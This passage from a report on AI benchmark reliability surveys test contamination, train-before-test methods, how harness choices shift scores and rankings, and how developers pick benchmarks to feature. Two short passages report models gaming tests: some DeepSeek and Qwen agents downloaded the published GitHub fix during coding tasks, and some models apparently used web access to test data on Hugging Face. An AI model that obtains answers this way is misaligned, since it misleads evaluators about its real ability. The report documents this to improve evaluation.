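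Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found that the matching was biased because only about ten workers had judged each new image, which made the selection rates noisy. Images that seemed as clear as the originals had often received high selection rates by chance, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law again. After the team remeasured the rates and corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

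### Kaggle's random split

Kaggle contests avoid the matching problem because the host randomly splits one set of test items into a public part and a private part, which is used for the final ranking. The two parts therefore normally differ only by chance. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests.

In 29 of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within about 2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive. The other five had larger gaps, but one had not split its items at random, one had data from only seven people, and three had only 90 to 209 items in their public or private part. In the four contests with the most submissions, one of which drew 35,247, the gap among the top tenth of entries was at most about one point. A stricter statistical test found more small discrepancies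 than chance would produce, so some mild overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, while SWE-bench Verified has 500.

Results for automated tuning are more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines computer searches for good training settings and reports no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of them and at least some in the rest.

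These results cover people who reuse a test without seeing its answers, so they offer little reassurance about contamination.

### New school mathematics problems

The closest parallel to the ImageNet study for language models is GSM1k, a remake of GSM8K by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to developers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, showed annotators three GSM8K problems and asked them to write new ones that took a set number of steps to solve, without help from a language model. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. After further checks, and a final cut to match the size of the answers in GSM8K, 1,205 of 2,108 problems remained.

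The team also checked whether the new problems were harder. People solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 from GSM8K. Annotators asked to pick out one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets. Harder questions are therefore a much weaker explanation for lower scores here than in the ImageNet study.

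Models from the Phi and Mistral families did consistently worse on the new problems, and the largest drops were about 8%. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did substantially worse. Frontier models of the time showed almost no drop, and some Claude models scored higher on the new set. Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K (rank correlation of about 0.6), so some had probably memorised part of it.

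Even the overfitted models could do arithmetic. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between its scores on the old and new problems. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the data for its largest model alone, and think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. If so, the absence of a gap does not show that the training data was clean.

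Testing closed models also meant sending the new questions to the developers' servers. The team believed that developers do not usually train on such data, but kept a few problems in reserve in case they did.

### Questions dated after the training data

Writing a thousand problems by hand is slow, and once they are public they can enter the next model's training data. Many newer tests therefore collect new questions continually and record their dates. LiveCodeBench takes programming problems from contest websites, so testers can use only those newer than a model's training data. Its sixth release has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, according to *SOD* (2026), a paper on small AI agents that uses it. *SWE-rebench* (2025) applies the idea to repairs of real software. Its team runs all models in the same harness and flags results that include tasks older than the model's release.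 DeepSWE, described in *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), instead has 113 newly written programming tasks whose solutions never entered the public versions of the software.

Mathematics competitions are another source of new questions. *MathArena* (2025) compares models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year. Many models did better on the 2024 problems, often by 10% to 20%, which *MathArena* attributes to contamination. But all the models faced the same 60 problems, so one unusually hard year would lower all their scores, and comparing more models would not rule this out. A search also found 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online in a similar form, so not all of them were entirely new.

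Two coding studies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, have better ways to check whether newer problems were simply harder. In *AlgoBench* (2026), the model solved 82.4% of problems from 2020 but 63.8% of those from 2024, a drop of 18.6 points. On altered versions of the same problems, its score fell only from about 44% to 41%. If the 2024 problems were harder, their altered versions probably should have been harder too, so most of the drop seems to come from exposure to the older problems in training. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o in four programming languages. In Java, it solved 52.0% of tasks from before its training data ended but only 32.8% of later ones. Its Scala score dropped by about 14 points, to 21.6%. There was no such drop in OCaml or Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. Harder tasks should have lowered all four scores, although the OCaml and Haskell scores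 were already so low that they had less room to fall.

Tests of newer models, mostly on other kinds of task, have found no consistent drop. *ORQA* (2026) contains professional questions, *LongSocialBench* (2026) tests the understanding of long online discussions, and *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except those for *FIRE-Bench*, which are F1 scores.

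| Test | Model | Items from before the training cutoff | Items from after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ORQA* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6 | 76.5 |
| *ORQA* | GPT-5.2 | 51.0 | 72.6 |
| *LongSocialBench* | Six closed frontier models (average) | 49.1 | 51.1 |
| *FIRE-Bench*, easy tasks | GPT-5 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| *FIRE-Bench*, medium tasks | GPT-5 | 38.6 | 31.7 |
| *FIRE-Bench*, hard tasks | GPT-5 | 18.2 | 22.5 |

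In *ORQA*, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on the newer questions as on the older ones. Not having seen a question shouldn't help a model answer it, so the newer questions were probably easier, which could hide an effect of exposure. The samples are also small, with only three newer questions for GPT-5.4. In *LongSocialBench*, the old discussions come from Stack Exchange and the new ones from Hacker News, so a difference in scores could be due to the source rather than the age of the discussions.

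In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), scores of current models fell on the 56 newest puzzles. Lack of exposure cannot explain the drops for three of these models, including Claude Opus 5.5, because their training data extended past the puzzles' dates. With 56 puzzles, the standard error of a drop is about 8 points, and only the three largest drops were more than twice that. The researchers say they cannot separate the effects of exposure and difficulty.

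Testing each model only on problems that appeared after its release can also make comparisons less fair, because a model from 2023 and one from 2025 then face different sets of problems. *CurveShift* (2026) filters LiveCodeBench this way and warns that its estimate then also reflects changes in the mix of problems. Testers can avoid this by using only problems newer than every model, but they may have few left.

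Rankings are not always as stable as they were in the ImageNet study. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tests models on 208 forecasting questions. A model whose training data extends past an event may know the outcome, and models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on such questions. When the researchers kept only the 94 questions whose outcomes came after the models' training data ended, the new ranking correlated at 0.53 with the original, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. Some of this change is due to chance, since a score on 94 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. But models with different cutoffs had also seen different numbers of outcomes, which is the unequal exposure that Hardt warned could distort rankings.

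New test questions offer little protection if the model can search the web during the test. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes an experiment in which some models' scores fell by 15% when researchers blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosted some of the test data.

### Training on the items or on the kind of task

Fresh questions can show that a model memorised particular test questions, but not that it practised the same kind of question, as the model trained on ten thousand transport problems did.

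In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by controlling the training data. They split a benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on one half, and tested it on both halves and on another benchmark of a related skill. Some runs used the exact items for training, and others used rewritten versions with the same underlying problem. The table shows accuracy for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

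| Benchmark and training | Half used for training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no extra training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact items | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, rewritten items | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP, no extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact items | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, rewritten items | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, training on half of the items raised the scores on both halves equally. A GSM1k-style remake would therefore have shown no gap between old and new questions, even though the model had gained 20 points from training on the test. Its score on the related benchmark did not change, but this is weak evidence that the skill was narrow, because the model started near chance there. On MBPP, training on the exact items mostly improved the score on those items, while training on rewritten versions also raised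 scores on the other half and on the related benchmark. Training on test items can therefore produce either memorisation or a broader skill, depending on the test.

The researchers also tested a more realistic proportion of rewritten test items, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR items, four for each item in one half of the test set. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than versions trained without the rewritten items. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the version trained without them got worse during training.

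Rewritten test questions are hard to keep out of training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's published training data and found equivalents of every MBPP problem and about 76% of the problems they checked from Codeforces, a programming contest site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents. Olmo's developers had filtered their data in good faith, and outsiders could find what the developers missed only because the data was public.

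Developers can also deliberately train for a type of task without using any test items. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and favours the closest ones. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to a benchmark question, so a search for leaked items would not flag them.

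### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) regard this kind of practice as acceptable or at least unavoidable, and compare it to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, but the organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes adopted it. The researchers likewise give every model the same practice before the test, which is the remedy Hardt recommends.

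They examined 56 base models, which have not yet had the additional training that turns a model into an assistant, on MMLU and GSM8K. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted the equation

score = *r* + α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*,

where *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *c* is the point at which models start to beat guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before the MMLU test, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The lead fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

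To check that practice could produce such leads, the researchers gave it to only some copies of the older models. Those copies then scored 9 points higher than the others on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K.

Another experiment helped rule out memorised answers. ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks, have four possible answers per question, but the usual method does not list them for the model. It compares the probabilities the model gives each answer as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable one. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When the researchers listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped with both methods, so the newer models' lead probably came from more practice with multiple-choice questions.

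Equal preparation also makes benchmarks rank models more similarly. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trained 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. If there were no ties, two benchmarks put 88% of pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%.

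Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that a small model's score on a mathematics test varied by over 16% depending on the dataset used to prepare it. Their alternative needs only one solved example. After training on it, the model answers the test's questions many times, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that match its most common one, without showing it the correct answers. On mathematics tests, specially trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter model led the original by an average of 27 points. The lead almost disappeared when all versions received this preparation. But models trained on the outputs of a much stronger model kept an advantage.

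A lead that disappears in such an experiment may still matter to users. The experiment shows that a little training can supply what the weaker model lacked, but people who use the models as released still get better answers from the stronger one. If practice on 600,000 problems taught the older models some arithmetic, the newer models' lead on GSM8K was partly a real lead in arithmetic. Scores after equal training are a better guide for a company that plans to train a model further on its own work.

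The method also works only if researchers can train every model being compared. The models in these experiments had published weights and at most 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. Outsiders can rarely train the leading closed models on equal terms, so they mostly have to rely on fresh questions. With those alone, they can't distinguish general ability from practice on the same kind of task.

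## Experiments that change the test setup and keep the model

Even with a closed model, outsiders can run the same questions twice and change only the harness. Any difference between the two scores comes from the harness or from chance.

For scale, leading models usually score within a few points of each other. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a table from a model-testing company, the top three models scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% in the same simple harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test, when all used a common harness. Some gaps are wider, such as Claude Opus 5's 8.1-point lead on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of command-line tasks, in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards*.

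### What each part of a harness does to a score

The prompt is the simplest part of the test setup. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four options each, so a tester has little to set beyond the wording of the instructions and how random the model's answers are. Epoch AI found that popular testing programs differ in these settings. When it tried several variants on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant. For the top models that Epoch AI checked, developers' published GPQA scores did not differ significantly from its own.

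Wording does more harm when instructions conflict. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents HAL, a Princeton-led project that runs many models in the same harnesses. In one of its benchmarks, the instructions were to return a blank if the model could not find the answer, but the harness instructions were to return an answer and set a separate marker to "false". Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their scores.

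Tests of agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, also supply tools. Zhang and colleagues report that adding one search tool raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, and in a separate test removed the command line. Each time, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, out of 45, changed by at most one. Internet access had a much larger effect on how models worked. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

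Limits on time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) turn unfinished work into failures. In Liu and Han's study of Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode ended an attempt when an answer reached its length limit, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed, and OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This suggests that the limit contributed to the gap, though the rise could be due to chance. More computing doesn't reliably help, however. In 21 of HAL's 36 comparisons, a setting that made the model reason for longer did not improve accuracy.

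The number of attempts changes what the score means. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If the harness counts the task as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds, the chance rises to 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Averaging the five results keeps the expected score at 60% but makes it vary less between runs.

Majority voting submits the model's most common answer. On a question with two possible answers, a majority vote over five answers raises a 60% chance of being right to 68% but lowers a 40% chance to 32%. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on the rest. On the AIME mathematics competition, OpenAI used a majority vote over 64 answers for its model o1 but over eight for o3, so those two scores came from different procedures.

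The programs an agent runs also need memory and processing power, and the makers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommend an amount of each for every task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with these amounts. When Anthropic enforced them as a strict ceiling, its system stopped any task that exceeded them even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Without a ceiling, 0.5% failed this way, and the same Claude model scored 6 points higher.

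Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Up to three times the recommended amount, extra memory mainly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway, and the score hardly changed. Beyond that, the model could use previously impossible approaches, such as installing large software libraries. A model that writes programs that use little memory may therefore rank higher on a small machine than on a large one. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, increasing the memory fivefold added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

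Some errors in scoring code become noticeable only when models get good. In CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the published code and data. The benchmark's scoring program penalised tiny rounding differences and some valid readings of ambiguous tasks. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the HAL team, reports that correcting these errors and removing one impossible task raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. Few people could have noticed the problem when the benchmark was new, because the best agents then scored about 20%.

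Scores also depend on how testers access a model, especially an open model, which several companies may host. Epoch AI ran the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, and its chart shows scores from below 40% to about 80%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts cut answers short, returned nothing or rejected requests when busy. Epoch AI deliberately counted these errors as wrong answers in this experiment but normally removes them before it publishes a score, so a tester who removed them would see a narrower range. The interface can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the industry's standard one.

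### Two rankings that depend on the harness

HAL tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 300 live-website tasks, such as finding clothes or housing. It ran each model in both Browser-Use, which automates a web browser, and SeeAct, which works from screenshots. HAL's results page, *Online Mind2Web*, lists the scores.

| Harness | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use | 32.0% | 40.0% | Claude by 8.0 points |
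| SeeAct | 42.3% | 36.7% | GPT-5 by 5.7 points |

With 300 tasks, each lead has a standard error of about 4 points if the results are independent, so GPT-5's lead in SeeAct could be luck. But changing the harness moved the gap between the models by 13.7 points, with a standard error of about 5.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the shift. Averaged over both harnesses, the models are about one point apart. HAL ran each combination only once, and the websites may have changed between runs.

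Another reversal involves developers' self-reported scores. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro in a plain command-line harness. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with the developers' figures and with a CAIS run of GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's programming harness.

| Setup | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
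| CAIS, common harness | 56.7% | 50.5% |
| CAIS, Codex | – | 54.7% |
| Developer's own report | 53.4% | 57.7% |

Claude leads by 6.2 points in the common harness, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 in the developers' reports. Codex accounts for 4.2 of the 7.2 points between CAIS's first score for GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's, and the other 3 could come from limits, hardware or luck. Anthropic's score for Claude is lower than CAIS's, so the developer's score is not always the higher one. Smaller GPT models gained even more from Codex. The smallest, GPT-5.4-nano, rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, which is higher than the full GPT-5.4 scored in the common harness.

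*Mingbird* (2026), a paper on harnesses for small models, cites a larger effect from a pre-registered study by Starace, in which the choice among three harnesses changed one model's score by up to 28 points. Which harness gives the higher score can also depend on the subject. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, the model Seed2.1 Pro did better in Codex on biology and chemistry but in Claude Code on physics.

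Tests of conduct have the same problem. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measures whether four models follow a bank's conduct rules. In a harness with a review step, qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly, the highest share of the four. When it had to find the rules through a search tool, it handled 82.1% correctly and came last. With 156 cases per combination of model and harness, the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models overlap, so the exact ranks are not reliable. However, the model's drop of over 11 points was statistically significant.

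### Separating the harness from luck

Most of these comparisons use a single run of each combination, but agents' results vary between runs. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. They therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged.

On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same setup typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did switching the harness. Switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that would have looked like a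 harness effect without the first run.

Particular pairs of harness and model still showed real effects. OpenCode, which did badly with Qwen3.8-27B, led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. Most of the differences Liu and Han found are smaller than those in other studies, probably partly because they compared mature, widely used harnesses. They describe an earlier comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A very large gap between harnesses may therefore mean that one of them did not work properly.

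Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. Their main example is Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the common harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The 9.5-point gap is about twice the spread among the six leading models. But models of similar strength are bound to have similar scores, so limiting the comparison to them partly guarantees this result. In *Agents' Last Exam*, another benchmark that Liu and Han cite, one model's scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the scores of twelve models in one harness varied by 16.8 points.

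Whether the harness spoils a ranking depends less on how much it raises scores than on whether it raises them equally. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyse 22 agent benchmarks, nine of them from HAL, and separate differences between models from the tendency of particular models to suit particular harnesses. If *m* is the variance from the models themselves, *h* the variance from how well model and harness fit together, and *a* the number of harnesses, then even with unlimited tasks the reliability of a model ranking cannot exceed

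*m* / (*m* + *h*/*a*).

If *m* and *h* are equal, reliability is at most 0.5 for a test in one harness and 0.8 for a test in four. Adding tasks reduces other errors but not the error due to the harness. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many tasks would raise reliability by no more than about 0.1 with the harnesses in their data.

They also estimate how closely the model rankings from two harnesses match. Agreement ranges from 0.15 to 0.85 across the benchmarks, where 1 is a perfect match. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its harness, have a reliability of at least 0.93. The scores can therefore be a good guide to which product works best even when they are a poor guide to which model is best. The estimates for single benchmarks are rough because HAL used only two or three harnesses for each.

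### Why a developer's harness suits its own model

A developer can get higher scores with its own harness without deceiving anyone. It trains the model on practice tasks with particular tools, so the model learns to edit files and run programs with them. The engineers who build the harness know how long the model's answers tend to be, when it needs a prompt to continue, and how they expect customers to use it. An outsider's harness gives the same model unfamiliar tools.

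Brand and Denain write in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) that developers optimise their models for some harnesses more than others. In their tests, some models often could not call the tools at all and failed tasks as a result. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the scores of models without that training varied much less. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that models search and run programs 1.5 to 2 times as much in their developers' harnesses as in a generic one, and score noticeably higher.

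On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in HAL's standard harness and 78% in Claude Code, before any correction of the scoring. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower in Claude Code, at 42% compared with 51% in the standard harness, although that is a difference of only four tasks. The HAL team suspects that Anthropic tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code. It also thinks the detailed instructions in its own harness, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

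Models do not always score higher in their own developer's harness. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than elsewhere on Liu and Han's hardest tasks. On the larger set it scored only about 2 points higher in Claude Code, and the difference was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, finds that developers' published scores are 2 to 4 points above the best results in open harnesses. It attributes the difference to choices such as prompt design, extra computing and picking the best of several answers.

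Some of that tuning may fit the harness to the benchmark more than to the model. Keeping the highest-scoring of ten prompts selects for luck, just as keeping the highest-scoring of ten model versions does. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model carries this risk.

### Tuned harnesses, common harnesses and shared methods

The best argument for a tuned harness is that a generic one can badly understate what a model can do. Brand and Denain got 33% on SWE-bench Verified from a version of DeepSeek R1 using their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a harness called Agentless. A score that is too low would mislead someone who wants to know whether a model can do a dangerous task. Buyers also use the model and harness together, which is why Scale AI tests them together.

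A common harness makes models easier to compare because it gives every model the same tools, limits and number of attempts. A developer cannot give its own model an advantage in any of these, or tune the setup to the test. For example, the maintainers of SWE-bench run a "Bash Only" ranking in which every model uses the same small program, as the programmer Simon Willison describes.

The same harness may suit some models better than others, though. To reduce this problem, the common harness described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* offers both an editing tool in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Common harnesses also become outdated. When Epoch AI improved its own in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It had to retest key models, and its main chart now leaves out the older results.

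The two kinds of test measure different things, so testers could run both. Zhang and colleagues want every published score to come with a description of its harness. For comparisons between models, they would accept either running every model in one fixed harness or running every model in several harnesses and counting how often the models' ranking changes. Liu and Han would also report a rerun with nothing changed alongside every claimed difference between harnesses.

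Under a broader proposal, an outside tester would run each new model in a standard setup and, if the developer wishes, in the developer's own harness, then publish both scores. Until such testers are in place, developers could agree on shared methods for public benchmarks and publish a joint report covering current and older models. They could still improve the methods, as long as they marked the new scores as not comparable with the old ones. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars, already does this when it changes its tests.

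Test setups differ between labs and between models from the same lab. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning and averaged five trials, but ran Opus 4.6 with reasoning and averaged 25. The number of trials mostly affects how precise a score is, but turning on reasoning could change the score itself, so some of the apparent progress between the two models may come from the setup.

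Developers have little incentive to give up this freedom, and thorough testing is expensive. Running each model twice in three harnesses costs about six times as much as running it once. HAL left Claude Opus 4.1 out of its website tasks because testing that model alone was expected to cost about $20,000.

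## What developers report, and whether their scores look inflated

Surveys of system cards and launch announcements show who runs the tests and which tests developers prefer to feature. Researchers have to compare the actual scores to find out whether they are inflated.

### Who carries out the tests in system cards

The survey *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified which organisation carried out each of 519 evaluations in system cards, and who funds that organisation. It classed 68% of the evaluations as internal. Outsiders did only about 166, or roughly two per card.

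The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and there are not many others to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter outside audits, describes a small group of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies, such as the US CAISI and the UK AISI. Many of the private evaluators focus on particular risks.

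Some outside evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The rest of the funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and the survey found it significantly more concentrated than random allocation would make it. This concentration matters even when no developer provides the money, because evaluators supported by the same foundation may all favour the risks it cares about and could all lose their income at once.

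The survey can only count what evaluators and funders disclose, and some disclose more than others. Epoch AI is fairly open, and its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, including over $34 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026. But to find out who paid for a particular piece of research, a reader may have to check the paper itself.

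System cards are selective too. Developers may leave out outside or internal tests, so the internal share of all testing could be higher or lower than 68%. The figure also counts a quick automated quiz the same as a month of expert work, and it doesn't measure whether the internal results are accurate.

### Which tests the announcements feature

Baack and colleagues looked at launch announcements instead. They used the Arena leaderboard and a Stanford University list of notable models to choose 11 developers, seven Western and four Chinese, then manually recorded every benchmark in those developers' 2025 announcements. The announcements named at least one benchmark for 112 of the 139 models.

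Few benchmarks appeared often. The most popular, AIME 2025, was in 46.8% of the announcements, the tenth most popular in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. 89 benchmarks, or 38.5% of the total, each appeared in only one model's announcement. Preferences also differed by region, with GPQA Diamond ranking first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones.

Developers also disagree about what a benchmark measures, so the same score can support claims about different abilities. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning. xAI first called it a test of coding and later a test of "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

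In 36 cases, a developer featured a benchmark that it had wholly or partly created. OpenAI did this with ten. Of the 36 benchmarks, 19 (52.8%) dated from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks in the survey. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers are increasingly featuring their own benchmarks. That may be right, but the survey covers only one year of announcements, and developers may always have preferred to feature their newest benchmarks.

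In practice, developers define progress through these choices. A developer selects a test, decides what to call the ability it measures and announces that the ability has improved. Most of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements, so it is usually hard to check whether competitors improved as much.

The most popular benchmarks cover a narrow range. By the researchers' classification, ten of the top 15 include mathematics. None of the 231 benchmarks tests for bias, vulnerability to hidden malicious instructions or any other safety problem. Developers do run safety tests, but they normally put the results in system cards, so a customer who reads only the announcements will see improvements in ability and no information about safety.

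Evidence that a test is faulty seems to have little effect on its popularity. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge, and estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. More than 60% of the exam's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after that review.

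### What GDPval counts as success

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 to measure whether models can do economically valuable work, shows how much a developer decides when it designs a test. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes how OpenAI chose that work. The company started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it took the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of digital work. An occupation qualified as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks, by weight, as digital. The resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, film editors and estate agents, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

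Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each of the 1,320 tasks has a request, usually reference files, and an expert's finished work. In one example, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a client as a spreadsheet. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 and kept the other 1,100 private.

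Another professional from the same occupation grades the expert's work and the model's work by comparing them without labels and choosing the better one. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that the best score had reached 74% by February 2026, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

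The 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. Because ties count, a model can score above 50% even if graders prefer the human's work more often than the model's. For example, a model with 40% wins, 15% ties and 45% losses would score 55%. All losses also count equally, so a report that loses because of bad formatting lowers the score as much as one that loses because of a serious error in its figures.

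This kind of work is difficult to judge. Each comparison took over an hour, and two graders agreed only 71% of the time. The comparisons were not completely blind, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's outputs sometimes included its name. Brand and Burnham add that OpenAI says little about how it got graders to think like a paying customer, who might care less about appearance.

Appearance may well have affected the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files and 45% on Excel files, but only 14% on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did particularly well on layout and GPT-5 on following instructions. However, plain text and slides come from different occupations, so differences in the tasks could explain part of the gap.

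Experienced professionals are a demanding comparison group, but the tasks leave out much of what they do, including physical work, conversations with colleagues or clients, and anything that requires confidential personal data or specialised company software. Each request also contains the full context, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client needs. When OpenAI removed some of the context, its model did worse.

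More than half of the tasks require web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are set in a period that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A newer model can look up what happened, so its score on such a task may rise even if its analysis is no better.

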